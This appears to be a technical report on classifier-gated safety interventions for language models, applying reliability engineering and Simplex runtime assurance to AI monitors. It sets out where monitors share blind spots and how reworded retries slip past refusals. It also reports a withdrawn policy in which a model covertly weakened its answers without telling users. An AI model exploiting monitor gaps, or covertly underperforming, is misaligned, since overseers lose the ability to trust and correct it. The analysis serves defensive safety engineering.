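In OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, the two larger models, Sol and Terra, have classifiers that read activations and can intervene while the model is writing, according to the system card. OpenAI tells users that a reply may pause while an additional automated check runs. The reply then continues, or the user sees "This content can't be shown." While waiting, the user may be able to retry with Luna, a faster but weaker model, but the software does not switch silently. After a series of risky requests, OpenAI can also temporarily check everything the account sends to Sol or Terra, including requests unrelated to biology or security.

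Anthropic made fallback the default in its own apps when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. At launch, if its classifiers associated a request with cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation (extracting a model's abilities to train a competitor), the request went to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic argued that an answer from Opus is a far better experience than a refusal from Fable.

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the classifiers currently check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories, so text the user never typed can trigger a switch to a weaker model. The user sees a notice and a label naming the model that answered, and the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. If the user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead, and the user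 chooses whether to edit the message or send it to a weaker model.

Developers who build on Fable have to enable the fallback themselves. Bricken and colleagues warn that features such as retry buttons often construct their own requests and can omit the setting. The user then gets a refusal instead of a weaker answer, so the mistake is inconvenient but not dangerous.

Different triggers can lead to different actions in the same product. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says Claude Opus 5.5 hands flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5. Opus 5.5 blocks attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning, with no fallback. The monitor in Opus 5 resembles the research system. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a probe reads the activations on every request and passes anything it flags to a second model,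 which judges the input and output.

One of Fable's interventions was originally hidden from users. The programmer Simon Willison drew attention to a policy in the model's system card under which Fable would detect requests about developing frontier language models and limit its effectiveness without telling the user. After an outcry, Anthropic replaced this with a visible switch to Opus 4.8. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff" and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Hiding an intervention gives an attacker less information about what triggers it, but users can't report false positives they don't notice, so the developer loses a way to find mistakes.

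### Published figures and their limits

Most of the published figures count interventions, not errors. At launch, Anthropic said Fable's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. SecurityBrief quotes a practitioner who interpreted this as a false-positive rate of roughly 5% and said legitimate security prompts had triggered the safeguards much more often in testing. Both can be true because the average includes many sessions unrelated to security. The 5% also can't be compared directly with Cunningham and colleagues' 0.05%, which is a share of queries in a narrower field.

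Anthropic deliberately accepted a high rate of false alarms to miss fewer harmful requests. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block anyway. After Amazon researchers reported a way around the cyber safeguards, the company trained a classifier that blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The 99% figure covers one known technique, so it is weak evidence of how often harmful requests using other techniques get through.

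A better monitor can reduce false triggers even if the intervention stays the same. Fable launched with almost all biology requests blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company rewrote the classifier's rules to specify in detail which harmless uses are exempt, then retrained it. In the company's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research requests, but does not report how often it misses them. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic expected about 85% fewer interventions on Opus 5, which has less restrictive classifiers, than on Fable.

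OpenAI's figures are less precise. It expected the GPT-5.3-Codex checks to affect "a very small portion of traffic". According to its GPT-5.6 system card, Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. The increase could come from missing less harmful activity, blocking more harmless activity, or both.

Anthropic has also changed how it bills for blocked requests. In June, it did not charge developers for the input when a classifier blocked a request before the reply began. By September, it was charging for such blocks in biology, distillation and frontier model development to disrupt coordinated attacks. It says false positives are rarest in these areas.

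Fallbacks also complicate independent testing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several organisations could not fully evaluate Fable because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. The fallback rate varied by benchmark and reached 100% on ProgramBench. A score published for Fable may therefore partly measure Opus, unless testers record which model produced each answer.

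## How reliable the whole chain is

A gated intervention stops a hazard only if the trigger fires, the actuator then works, and it works in time. Each step depends on the one before it, so the chance of success is a product:

P(hazard stopped) = P(trigger fires, given a hazard) × P(actuator works, given that the trigger fired) × P(it acts in time, given that it works)

Suppose the chat assistant uses a refusal vector. The probe fires on 95% of dangerous exchanges, the vector produces a refusal in 90% of those, and the refusal always comes in time. The chain then stops 0.95 × 0.90 × 1 = 0.855 of dangerous exchanges, so 14.5% get through. If one refusal in ten came only after the user had read the dangerous part, the last factor would be 0.9 and about 23% would get through.

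A developer can also use the formula to decide what to improve. Raising the probe's rate from 95% to 99% reduces the share that gets through from 14.5% to 10.9%. Raising the vector's rate from 90% to 99% instead reduces it to 6%.

When every part is fairly reliable, adding the failure rates is almost as accurate as multiplying the success rates. Lundteigen and Rausand do this for a plant's sensors, logic unit and valves in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*. Here the sum is 5% + 10% = 15%, close to the exact 14.5%.

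The words "given that the trigger fired" matter when developers test the parts separately. Leaving the refusal vector on for every input measures how often it works on all hazards, including those the probe would miss. If the vector fails on 10% of all hazards and the probe misses 5%, then 15% get through when the two groups don't overlap, and 10% when the vector also fails on everything the probe misses. Overlap therefore does no harm within one chain, although it does between two chains.

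### A second chain and common causes

Suppose the company adds a second, identical chain, and either one can stop the answer. If the chains fail independently, both fail on 0.145 × 0.145 = 2.1% of hazards.

Identical chains rarely fail independently. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, divide the cause of a joint failure into a root cause and a coupling factor, which exposes several parts to that root cause. In one of their examples, solids plug a tap that two pressure sensors both measure through. The solids are the root cause, and the shared tap is the coupling factor.

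The usual way to account for this is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. It assumes that a fraction β of each chain's failures come from common causes that disable every chain at once, and that the remaining failures are independent. If q is the chance that one chain fails, then

P(both fail) ≈ ((1 − β) · q)² + β · q

With q = 0.145 and β = 0.1, this is 0.0170 + 0.0145, or about 3.2%. A third identical chain would lower the figure to 1.7%. The figure would stay above 1.45% however many chains the company added, because extra chains reduce only the independent part.

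Engineers often estimate β from a checklist. The one in IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, gives values from 1% to 10% for sensors and valves. For *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (2015), Hauge, Hoem and colleagues reviewed about 12,000 maintenance reports from six oil and gas installations and suggested values of 11% to 20%, depending on the equipment. An industry handbook had assumed 5% to 7% for the same equipment. The number of common-cause failures varied widely between installations, so the suggested values are averages that may not fit a particular plant. At β = 0.2, the top of the suggested range, the two chains would both fail on 4.2% of hazards.

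Engineers can include a specific, known common cause separately in the calculation. If both of the company's chains run on one server, for example, the server's monitoring software is another link that both chains need, so the calculation includes the chance that it has crashed.

### Why learned monitors miss the same inputs

Two probes on the same model read the same activations, so a dangerous request whose activations look harmless may get past both. The same problem can arise when two monitors share training examples, or when a probe shares them with the model's own refusal training.

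Monitors can miss the same inputs even without such a connection, because some hazards are harder to recognise than others. Suppose nine dangerous requests in ten are plainly worded, and each of two monitors misses 1% of them. The tenth is vague, and each monitor misses 41% of requests like it. Overall, each monitor misses 5%. Even if their mistakes are independent within each group, the two together miss

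0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.41² ≈ 1.7%

This is almost seven times the 0.25% that comes from squaring the overall rate.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, looked for shared failures among seven safeguards around a language model. Excluding one safeguard that blocked nearly everything, differences in how easily each harmful request succeeded against the unprotected model accounted for 71% of the correlation between safeguards. They couldn't attribute the shared failures to particular pairs of safeguards, because repeating the test with no safeguards produced about as much correlation.

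In the same study, predictions based on measuring each safeguard alone underestimated how many harmful requests would get through the assembled system, where there was enough data to tell. They also underestimated needless refusals, predicting 60% when the true figure was 83%. This is partly because some safeguards alter the prompt, so later ones receive different input than they did when tested alone.

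For two monitors that read the same input, the chance that both miss a hazard is

P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + ρ · √(m₁(1 − m₁) · m₂(1 − m₂))

Here m₁ and m₂ are the missed-demand rates, and ρ is the correlation between the misses, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated. Alotaibi and Ahmed use this formula for safeguards, but it holds for any pair of yes-or-no errors.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured such correlations among nine language models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. If two monitors each missed 5% of hazards and their errors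 had a correlation of 0.39, 2.1% of hazards would get past both. The beta-factor model gives the same result if β is about 40%, twice the highest value that Hauge and colleagues suggested for plant equipment.

Kohli summarised the loss as an effective number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) · ρ)

For k = 9 models and ρ = 0.39, this gives about 2.2 independent models. Even an unlimited number of similar models would be equivalent to 1/ρ, or about 2.6. The items deliberately included many that people disagree on, so a monitor for clear-cut hazards might do better. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a similar loss in a panel of ten models judging answer quality. The panel was equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges, and changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors.

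Buying monitors from different companies may therefore help less than a designer would expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. This doesn't translate directly into a value of β, because it counts only questions that both models got wrong. The more accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, which is more worrying for the future. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend.

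Evidence is mixed on whether combining different kinds of monitor helps. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a text classifier made less correlated errors than two text classifiers did. But *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two different kinds of judge tended to be wrong in the same places, so combining them in a cascade gained little. A developer can test a particular pair by running both monitors on the same hazards and counting how many both miss.

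### How voting changes the errors

With several monitors, the designer has to decide how many must agree before the gate opens. A one-of-two rule lets either monitor open it, a two-of-two rule requires both, and a two-of-three rule requires any two.

The table assumes each monitor misses 5% of hazards and trips on 0.1% of harmless exchanges. The "shared" columns use the beta-factor model with β = 0.1 for both kinds of error.

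| Rule | Missed hazards, independent | Missed hazards, shared | Spurious trips per million, independent | Spurious trips per million, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 5% | 5% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| One of two | 0.25% | 0.7% | 2,000 | 1,900 |
| Two of two | 9.75% | 9.3% | 1 | 101 |
| Two of three | 0.7% | 1.1% | 3 | 102 |

A one-of-two rule, which trips when either monitor signals, misses the fewest hazards but nearly doubles the spurious trips of a single monitor. A two-of-two rule, which trips only when both signal, does the reverse. A two-of-three rule needs a third monitor but improves on a single monitor in both respects, which explains its popularity in industrial plants, where missed demands and unnecessary shutdowns can both be very expensive.

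Common causes remove much of the benefit of voting, although two-of-three voting still trips on only a tenth as many harmless exchanges as a single monitor. But shared errors slightly reduce misses under two-of-two voting. Either monitor's miss keeps that gate shut, so fewer hazards are missed in total when both monitors miss the same ones. The beta-factor model assumes that a common cause always affects every monitor, so it can't represent a cause that disables only two of the three.

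Many of the designs described earlier amount to voting systems. CAST's "or" rule is a one-of-two vote when it joins two conditions. A cascade whose second stage makes the final decision is a two-of-two vote, because the gate opens only if both stages flag the exchange. Such a cascade would normally miss more hazards than its second stage alone, but the first stage's low threshold keeps the number of additional misses small.

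Voting among monitors does not make the actuator more reliable. If two of three monitors with shared errors fire on 98.9% of hazards and the refusal vector still works 90% of the time, 11% of hazards get through. To do much better, the company would need a better actuator or a second one, such as a prewritten refusal that replaces the steered model's response when the model keeps answering.

### Probability of failure on demand

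The failure rates so far have been the share of hazards in which a component fails. For a valve, engineers usually start from how often hidden faults arise over time. A shut-off valve stuck open looks normal until someone tests it or needs it to close.

Suppose such faults arise at a constant rate λ per hour, and the operator tests the valve every τ hours. The chance that the valve is stuck t hours after a successful test is about λt, as long as this number is small. It rises from 0 just after a test to λτ just before the next one, so its average is half the maximum:

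average probability of failure on demand ≈ λ · τ / 2

Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of a component that develops two hidden dangerous faults per million hours and is tested once a year (every 8,760 hours). Its average probability of failure on demand is 0.000002 × 8,760 / 2 ≈ 0.0088, a little under 1%. Testing it twice a year would halve that probability. With yearly tests, it passes about 56 on average before it fails one.

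If either of two valves is enough and the operator tests both on the same day, the average probability that both are stuck is (λτ)²/3. This is a third higher than the (λτ)²/4 we would get by squaring the average for one valve, because both valves are most likely to be stuck at the same time, just before the next test. The calculation with plain and vague requests worked the same way, with the difficulty of the request in place of the time since the last test.

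Common-cause faults quickly come to dominate the probability of failure in systems with redundant components. They account for about seven-eighths of it in a two-of-three system with yearly tests, one hidden fault per component per million hours, and β = 0.1, meaning that a tenth of component faults have a common cause.

IEC 61508 groups the resulting figures into four safety integrity levels, or SILs:

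| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Demands per failure |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The chat assistant's single chain fails on 14.5% of demands, so it doesn't even reach SIL 1. Two chains with β = 0.1 fail on 3.2%, which meets SIL 1. Adding more identical chains could not reach SIL 2, because common causes alone would still cause failures on 1.45% of demands. To earn a level, a system must also meet the standard's requirements for avoiding design and software mistakes.

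The levels in the table apply to functions that act rarely. If a tank's overfill protection faces one demand every ten years and fails on 1% of demands, it lets through one overfill every 1,000 years on average. A chat service with a million exchanges a day, one in 10,000 of them dangerous, faces 100 demands a day, so the same 1% failure rate would let through an average of one dangerous answer a day. For functions with frequent demands, the standard uses dangerous failures per hour instead.

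### What carries over to learned monitors

The chain formula, the voting rules and the limit from common-cause failures all apply to learned monitors, because they depend only on how failures combine, not on what causes them. The test-interval formula applies much less well.

A valve sticks because of corrosion, dirt or wear, so it may work in January and fail on the same demand in June. A classifier doesn't wear out, so a request that gets past it today will normally get past it tomorrow, and running the test set twice as often won't change that. The 5% missed-demand rate is an average over different inputs, not over time, so it changes when the inputs change, even if the classifier stays the same.

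The software around the classifier can develop hidden faults over time, and λτ/2 is useful for these. Suppose an update accidentally disconnects the gate once every 1,000 days on average, and nobody notices until the next test. The gate would then be disconnected about 0.05% of the time with a daily test and about 1.5% with a monthly test. Both figures are small next to the 14.5% of hazards that already get through, but the monthly one would matter if the monitor missed very few hazards.

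A user who receives a refusal can also reword the question and try again, whereas the pressure in a vessel doesn't respond to a valve's earlier success. If each attempt had an independent 14.5% chance of getting through, at least one of ten would succeed 79% of the time. Attempts by one person are not independent, so the actual figure could be higher or lower. Still, the failure rate for a single exchange understates the risk from a persistent user.

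The evidence for a learned monitor's error rates comes from labelled examples instead of years of service. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the minimum number of examples needed to set a threshold with 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is at most α:

number of independent harmless cases ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − α)

This is 59 cases for α = 5% and about 3,000 for the 0.1% in the chat example. By the same arithmetic, a developer needs at least 59 independent hazards with no misses to support a claim of 95% sensitivity, meaning that the trigger fires on 95% of hazards. A claim of 99.99% sensitivity would need about 30,000. All of these cases have to resemble the ones that will occur when the monitor is in use.

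In one of Gao's tests, the data included thousands of readings from a web-browsing agent, but they came from only a few kinds of task. That left 23 independent harmless groups for setting the threshold, too few to support a false-positive rate of even 10%.

### How many trips are genuine

A trigger that is usually right about each input can still be wrong most of the times it fires. Suppose one exchange in 10,000 is hazardous, the trigger's sensitivity is 95%, and its false-positive rate is 0.1%. A million exchanges then include 100 hazards and 999,900 harmless exchanges. The trigger fires on 95 of the hazards and about 1,000 of the harmless exchanges, so only about 9% of its firings are correct.

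In symbols, with p for the share of hazardous exchanges, s for sensitivity and f for the false-positive rate:

share of trips that are genuine = p · s / (p · s + (1 − p) · f)

Increasing the sensitivity to 100% hardly helps, because it adds only five genuine trips. Reducing the false-positive rate helps much more. If the monitors' errors were independent, 97% of trips under the two-of-three rule would be genuine. With β = 0.1, only about half would be, because about 100 harmless exchanges would set off all three monitors at once.

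The same reasoning applies to Cunningham and colleagues' system, which flagged 0.05% of live traffic. If 0.01% of exchanges were dangerous, at most a fifth of the flags could be genuine, even if the system caught every dangerous exchange. They don't report the true share of dangerous traffic, so the real proportion of genuine flags could be higher or much lower.

Whether 9% is acceptable depends on what the gate does. If it sends cases to a human reviewer, the reviewer will read about 11 harmless exchanges for every dangerous one, and may start to assume every case is harmless. If it switches to a fallback model, most affected users only get lower-quality responses.

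The false-positive rate also has to be calculated for the unit that the intervention affects. A rate of 0.1% per exchange becomes about 2% for a conversation with 20 exchanges, if the errors are independent and one false positive ends the conversation. Gao points out that a false-positive rate of 5% per check becomes 40% over ten independent checks. If the checks tend to make the same errors, the combined rate is lower, but it can't fall below 5%.

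Gao also tested probes that predicted whether an AI agent would carry out a planted instruction. Each task had ten attempts, and Gao counted a task as a false alarm if the probe tripped on any safe attempt. Two monitors with thresholds meant to limit the false-alarm rate to 10% reached 18.7% and 20% on new tasks. The threshold calculation had already allowed for repeated attempts, so the rates were probably higher because the new tasks differed from those used to set the thresholds.

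To estimate a chain's reliability with these formulas, a developer needs the sensitivity and false-positive rate at the threshold the system will use. Published detection scores don't supply these numbers. One of Gao's probes scored 0.92 out of 1 for ranking unsafe attempts above safe ones, but at the threshold meant to keep false alarms to 5%, it detected none of the 38 tasks that included an unsafe attempt. Gao had planned for at least 40 such tasks and therefore treats the sample as too small for a firm conclusion.

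### When a gate beats acting on every input

The earlier comparison between gated and always-on interventions assumed that the actuator always works. The full calculation includes the actuator's success rate, e, and treats it as the same for every hazard. Let C be the loss from intervening in a harmless exchange and H the harm from a hazard that gets through.

With e included, the average cost of an always-on intervention is

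(1 − p) · C + p · (1 − e) · H

The average cost of a gated intervention is

(1 − p) · f · C + p · (1 − s · e) · H

Subtracting the second cost from the first shows that the gate is better when

(1 − p)(1 − f) · C > p · e · (1 − s) · H

The left side is what the gate saves on harmless exchanges. The right side is the harm from hazards that the trigger misses but an always-on actuator would have stopped. With p = 0.0001, f = 0.001, s = 0.95 and e = 0.9, the gate is better unless H is more than about 222,000 times C.

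A less reliable actuator raises this limit. The limit would be about 200,000 with a perfect actuator and about 2 million with one that works 10% of the time. A weak actuator would have failed on most of the missed hazards anyway, so leaving it on gains little.

This doesn't mean that a gate with a weak actuator is worth having. The company could also do nothing, and the gate is better than that only if

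p · s · e · H > (1 − p) · f · C

In the example, this requires H to be at least about 12 times C, so the gate is the best of the three options when a missed hazard is between about 12 and 222,000 times as bad as a needless intervention. Below that range, not intervening at all is better. Above it, the company should intervene in every exchange or find a better trigger.

Dividing the upper limit by the lower one gives s(1 − f) / (f(1 − s)), or about 19,000. This ratio depends only on the quality of the trigger. The share of hazards and the actuator's success rate move both limits up or down by the same factor. If hazards were ten times as common, both limits would fall to about a tenth. A second monitor under the one-of-two rule, with β = 0.1, would raise the upper limit from 222,000 to about 1.6 million, but the additional spurious trips would also raise the lower limit from 12 to 21.

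Gao's version of the comparison also subtracts the cost of running the monitor. This cost is tiny for a probe, but for a large classifier that reads every exchange, it could matter more than the spurious trips. Gao did not measure the costs of false alarms or missed hazards, and a company would usually have to estimate them. The range in the example is wide, so a rough estimate of H/C is often sufficient unless it falls near one of the limits.

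The assumption that the actuator works equally well on every hazard is harder to defend. If the refusal vector tends to fail on the same requests the probe misses, turning it on for everyone would stop fewer of those requests than the formula predicts, and the gate would remain the better choice at even higher values of H. A developer can check this by testing the vector on the hazards the probe missed.

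## When the gate opens, when it closes, and feedback

A trigger can correctly detect a hazard and still fire too late. The formula for the whole chain covered this with one factor, the chance that the intervention acts in time. Vehicle and aircraft engineers work out this factor in detail by calculating the last moment at which an intervention can still succeed and setting the trigger to fire before it.

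### Reaction delay and stopping distance

Suppose a car is heading for a wall at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), and its automatic brakes can slow it by 8 metres per second every second. The distance it needs is

distance = v · t + v² / (2a)

where v is the speed, t the delay before the brakes engage and a the deceleration. With a delay of half a second, the car covers 10 metres before it begins to brake and another 25 while braking, so the trigger has to fire at least 35 metres from the wall. If the designer forgot the delay and set the trigger at 25 metres, the car would hit the wall at about 45 km/h, even though the sensor, the trigger and the brakes all worked.

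At twice the speed, the car needs 120 metres, more than three times as far. At the original speed, it needs about 39 metres instead of 35 if the driver is still accelerating at 3 metres per second squared when the trigger fires.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes allowed states from safe states. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour is in an allowed state because it hasn't hit anything, but it isn't safe because no brakes could stop it in time. A trigger that fires only after the system leaves the allowed states will always be too late to prevent the failure.

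The chat assistant also keeps writing for a while after a dangerous passage begins. Suppose it writes 80 tokens per second, and its probe averages scores over the last 16 tokens, as Cunningham and colleagues do in training. If harmless tokens score −3, dangerous ones score 3 and the trigger fires when the average exceeds 2, it fires at the 14th dangerous token. If the software then takes a quarter of a second to cut off the reply, the assistant sends another 20 tokens. By then the user has seen 34 tokens of the dangerous passage, perhaps two sentences. The company could prevent this by always keeping the latest 40 tokens off the screen, which would delay every answer by half a second.

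### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001, builds the stopping-distance calculation into the design. It has an advanced controller that performs well but can't be proven safe, a simple backup controller that can, and a monitor that switches from the first to the second. In this report's terms, the switch is the gate and the backup controller is the actuator. The wider family of designs is called runtime assurance.

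The monitor's threshold for switching to the backup depends on what the backup can do. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a rover whose backup brakes as hard as possible. Before each command reaches the motors, the monitor checks whether the rover could follow it for one time step and still stop short of every obstacle. If it couldn't, the backup takes over immediately, while it can still stop the rover in time.

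Hobbs and colleagues describe two ways to find the boundary. Engineers can calculate the whole set of safe states in advance, which makes the check quick but becomes impractical for complicated systems. Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the backup manoeuvre from the current state at every step. This works better in a changing environment, but the forecast becomes less reliable the longer the manoeuvre takes.

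The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system continually simulates the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled its wings level and pulled up, and starts that manoeuvre when the simulated path reaches a safety buffer above the terrain. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a tight turn, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

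Firing too early also causes problems. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and started a recovery when they reached the limit of their comfort. From the results, the developers decided that an automatic recovery was not a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. The system therefore has a 1.5-second window in which it can start a recovery without annoying the pilot or letting the plane crash. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to turn the system off, after which it would miss every case where a recovery was needed.

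The advanced controller can also be late. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) run a neural controller and its safety monitor in isolated compartments of one chip. Neural networks on ordinary operating systems produce their outputs after unpredictable delays, so the design can treat a missed deadline as a reason to switch. Communication between the compartments also takes time, which the designer has to add to the reaction delay.

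A backup also needs a safe state to put the system in. A car can stop, but a fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in midair, so its backup may fly in circles. Ending a chat reply is like stopping the car, since no more text appears. Interrupting an agent halfway through moving a company's files between servers is more like stopping the aircraft, since some files could end up on neither server. The designer therefore needs to identify safe stopping points before the job begins.

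### Checking the backup while the system runs

The original Simplex needs a backup controller that engineers have proved safe in advance, and for many systems nobody knows how to build one. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces this proof with a check at every step. The advanced controller proposes one command, and the backup controller extends it into a full plan that ends in a state where the system can safely remain, such as at rest. A decision module then simulates the plan. If the plan is safe, the module stores it and carries out the first command; otherwise it continues with the plan it stored earlier.

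The same car is 50 metres from the wall, with a check every half second and no other delay. The advanced controller would keep it driving at 20 metres per second.

1. One more step would take the car to 40 metres. It needs 25 to stop, so the module accepts the command and stores "then brake fully".
2. The next step would take it to 30 metres. This still leaves room, so the module accepts again.
3. The next would take it to 20 metres, which is too close. The module rejects the command and carries out the stored plan, and the car stops 5 metres from the wall.

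The car never needs a trustworthy backup at the moment of danger, because it already has a plan that passed the check. Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system stays safe even if both controllers give bad commands or the check takes too long. The proof assumes that the car starts with a safe plan, the module accepts only safe plans, and its model of the car and surroundings is accurate. In a simulation of 15 aircraft crossing a circle, the neural networks alone caused a collision. With the checks, the aircraft kept 1,500 feet apart and flew in a pattern like a roundabout.

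Safety alone is trivial to achieve, since a module that rejected every new plan would also be safe. Mehmood and colleagues therefore also prove that the advanced controller keeps full control if all its commands are recoverable and the backup and decision module find and accept a safe plan whenever one exists.

The last assumption about the model is the obstacle to using this design on a chat assistant. Engineers can use physics to predict where a braking car will be in two seconds, but there is no comparable equation for what a user will do with a paragraph. A developer can therefore reuse the idea of a plan prepared in advance, such as a prewritten refusal, but not the proof.

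*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness, a backup that is safe but crude. It extends an earlier system for self-driving cars in which the safety layer could override the main system only by stopping the car. In the new version, the safety layer first sends the broken constraint, such as an obstacle the main system missed, back to the main system and requests a new action. It stops the car only if that action also fails the check. The equivalent for a chat assistant would be to have the model rewrite its answer before the software refuses. The second attempt takes time, though, so the trigger has to fire earlier.

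### Rules for closing the gate

The designer needs a rule for returning control once the backup has taken over. A momentary gate, the simplest option, closes as soon as the score drops below the threshold. A latch stays open until something resets it. Hysteresis uses two thresholds, a high one to open the gate and a lower one to close it. A cooldown disables the trigger for a set time after each intervention.

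The table applies these rules to an invented series of nine scores from the chat assistant's probe: 0.85, 0.92, 0.88, 0.93, 0.87, 0.91, 0.70, 0.40 and 0.95. The gate opens above 0.9.

| Rule | Behaviour on the nine scores | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Momentary gate | Opens four times, for one score each | Switches on and off around the threshold |
| Hysteresis, closing below 0.6 | Opens at the second score, closes at the eighth, reopens at the ninth | Stays open for a while after the hazard has passed |
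| Latch | Opens at the second score and stays open | One false alarm affects everything until the reset |
| Cooldown of three scores | Acts at the second and sixth scores | Ignores the ninth score, the highest of all |

Hobbs and colleagues call the rapid switching of a momentary gate chatter. In machines, it can wear out actuators, interrupt other components and give passengers an unpleasant ride. Hysteresis and blending the two controllers' commands near the boundary both reduce chatter. Blending is the physical counterpart of a partly open gate. Nesti and colleagues say that alternating between two controllers can make a system unstable if the designer doesn't handle the switching properly.

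A latch needs a release condition, which Hobbs and colleagues say can be a fixed time, a particular state of the system, or a human operator's decision. The F-16 system stays latched until the aircraft is clear of the terrain. When Claude Fable 5 hands a conversation to a weaker model, the user resets the latch by switching back.

CAST is also a latch, because its steering stays on for the rest of the answer once the gate opens. This prevents chatter, but a gate that stayed shut for a harmless-looking prompt can't open later if the answer turns dangerous.

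Phan and colleagues say the traditional Simplex never hands control back. Their neural version adds two rules for doing so. The first simulates the neural controller for a number of steps and returns control only if it wouldn't cross the switching boundary. The second returns control once the system is far enough from the boundary, which for the car might mean 10 metres more than its stopping distance. Both rules require more than being on the right side of the boundary, so they work as a form of hysteresis. A poor choice of rule reduces performance but not safety, because the monitor keeps checking and can switch again. In their experiments, the exact number of steps or distance made little difference.

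Returning control achieves little if the controller repeats its mistake. Phan and colleagues therefore keep retraining the neural controller while the backup is in control, and penalise every command that would have crossed the boundary. They tested the penalty on a simulated inverted pendulum, a pole that the controller has to keep upright. Some controllers learned from the backup's command in place of each bad one, while others learned from their own bad command together with a penalty. After a million training steps, they ran each controller from 1,000 random starting positions without a backup. Controllers trained on the replacements crossed the boundary in every run, and those trained with penalties never did. A gate that corrects a learning system without signalling the mistake can keep the system from learning to avoid it.

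### Early influence and late evidence

Simplex monitors usually have an equation for the last safe moment to intervene. A monitor that reads text as a model writes it has no such equation. It also has less chance to change the outcome as the text grows, even though the evidence improves. Trivedi, Surineni and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in *Trajectory-Triggered Sparse Collaborative Decoding*.

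In their design, a small "draft" model solves a problem step by step. When a trigger fires, a stronger model writes a short passage. The software adds this passage to the text, and the draft model continues from there. The only hazard here is a wrong answer to a mathematics problem, but the timing problem would be the same if the answer were dangerous.

The draft model's uncertainty about its next token is the obvious signal to monitor, but it was almost useless, with detection scores of about 0.5, which is chance. A model can be confident on a wrong path, or hesitate and still recover. The history of that uncertainty worked much better. The team took 12 measurements at each token, summarised each by seven statistics such as its average, spread and trend, and added the length of the text. A logistic classifier, the same kind as the simple probe, combined these 85 numbers into a risk score.

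For one draft model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the detection score was 0.60 after 16 tokens, 0.82 after 128 and 0.86 for the complete solution. To measure influence, the team altered one or eight tokens at various positions and recorded how often the final text changed. Early changes had the most effect. (This shows how much an intervention can alter the text, which isn't the same as how much it can improve the answer.)

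A warm-up prevents the trigger from making any call in the first 16 tokens, a cooldown requires at least 8 tokens between calls, and a budget allows at most three calls per problem. Without the cooldown, an uncertain passage just after a correction could immediately set off another call. An uncertain passage before the correction presumably also keeps the risk score high for some time afterwards, because the score summarises the whole text so far.

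The table gives the percentage of problems the draft model solved alone, with help at the best fixed point in the text, and with help timed by the learned trigger. MATH-500 is a set of harder problems.

| Draft model and helper | Problems | Alone | Fixed schedule | Learned trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, GPT-4o mini | GSM8K | 74.5 | 86.5 | 91.8 |
| Llama 1B, GPT-4o mini | GSM8K | 47.8 | 75.0 | 88.8 |
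| Qwen 0.5B, GPT-4o mini | GSM8K | 48.0 | 69.5 | 89.5 |
| Qwen 0.5B, GPT-4o mini | MATH-500 | 24.5 | 37.5 | 32.0 |
| Qwen 0.5B, GPT-4o | MATH-500 | 24.5 | 34.5 | 41.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, GPT-4o mini | MATH-500 | 42.5 | 46.5 | 42.0 |

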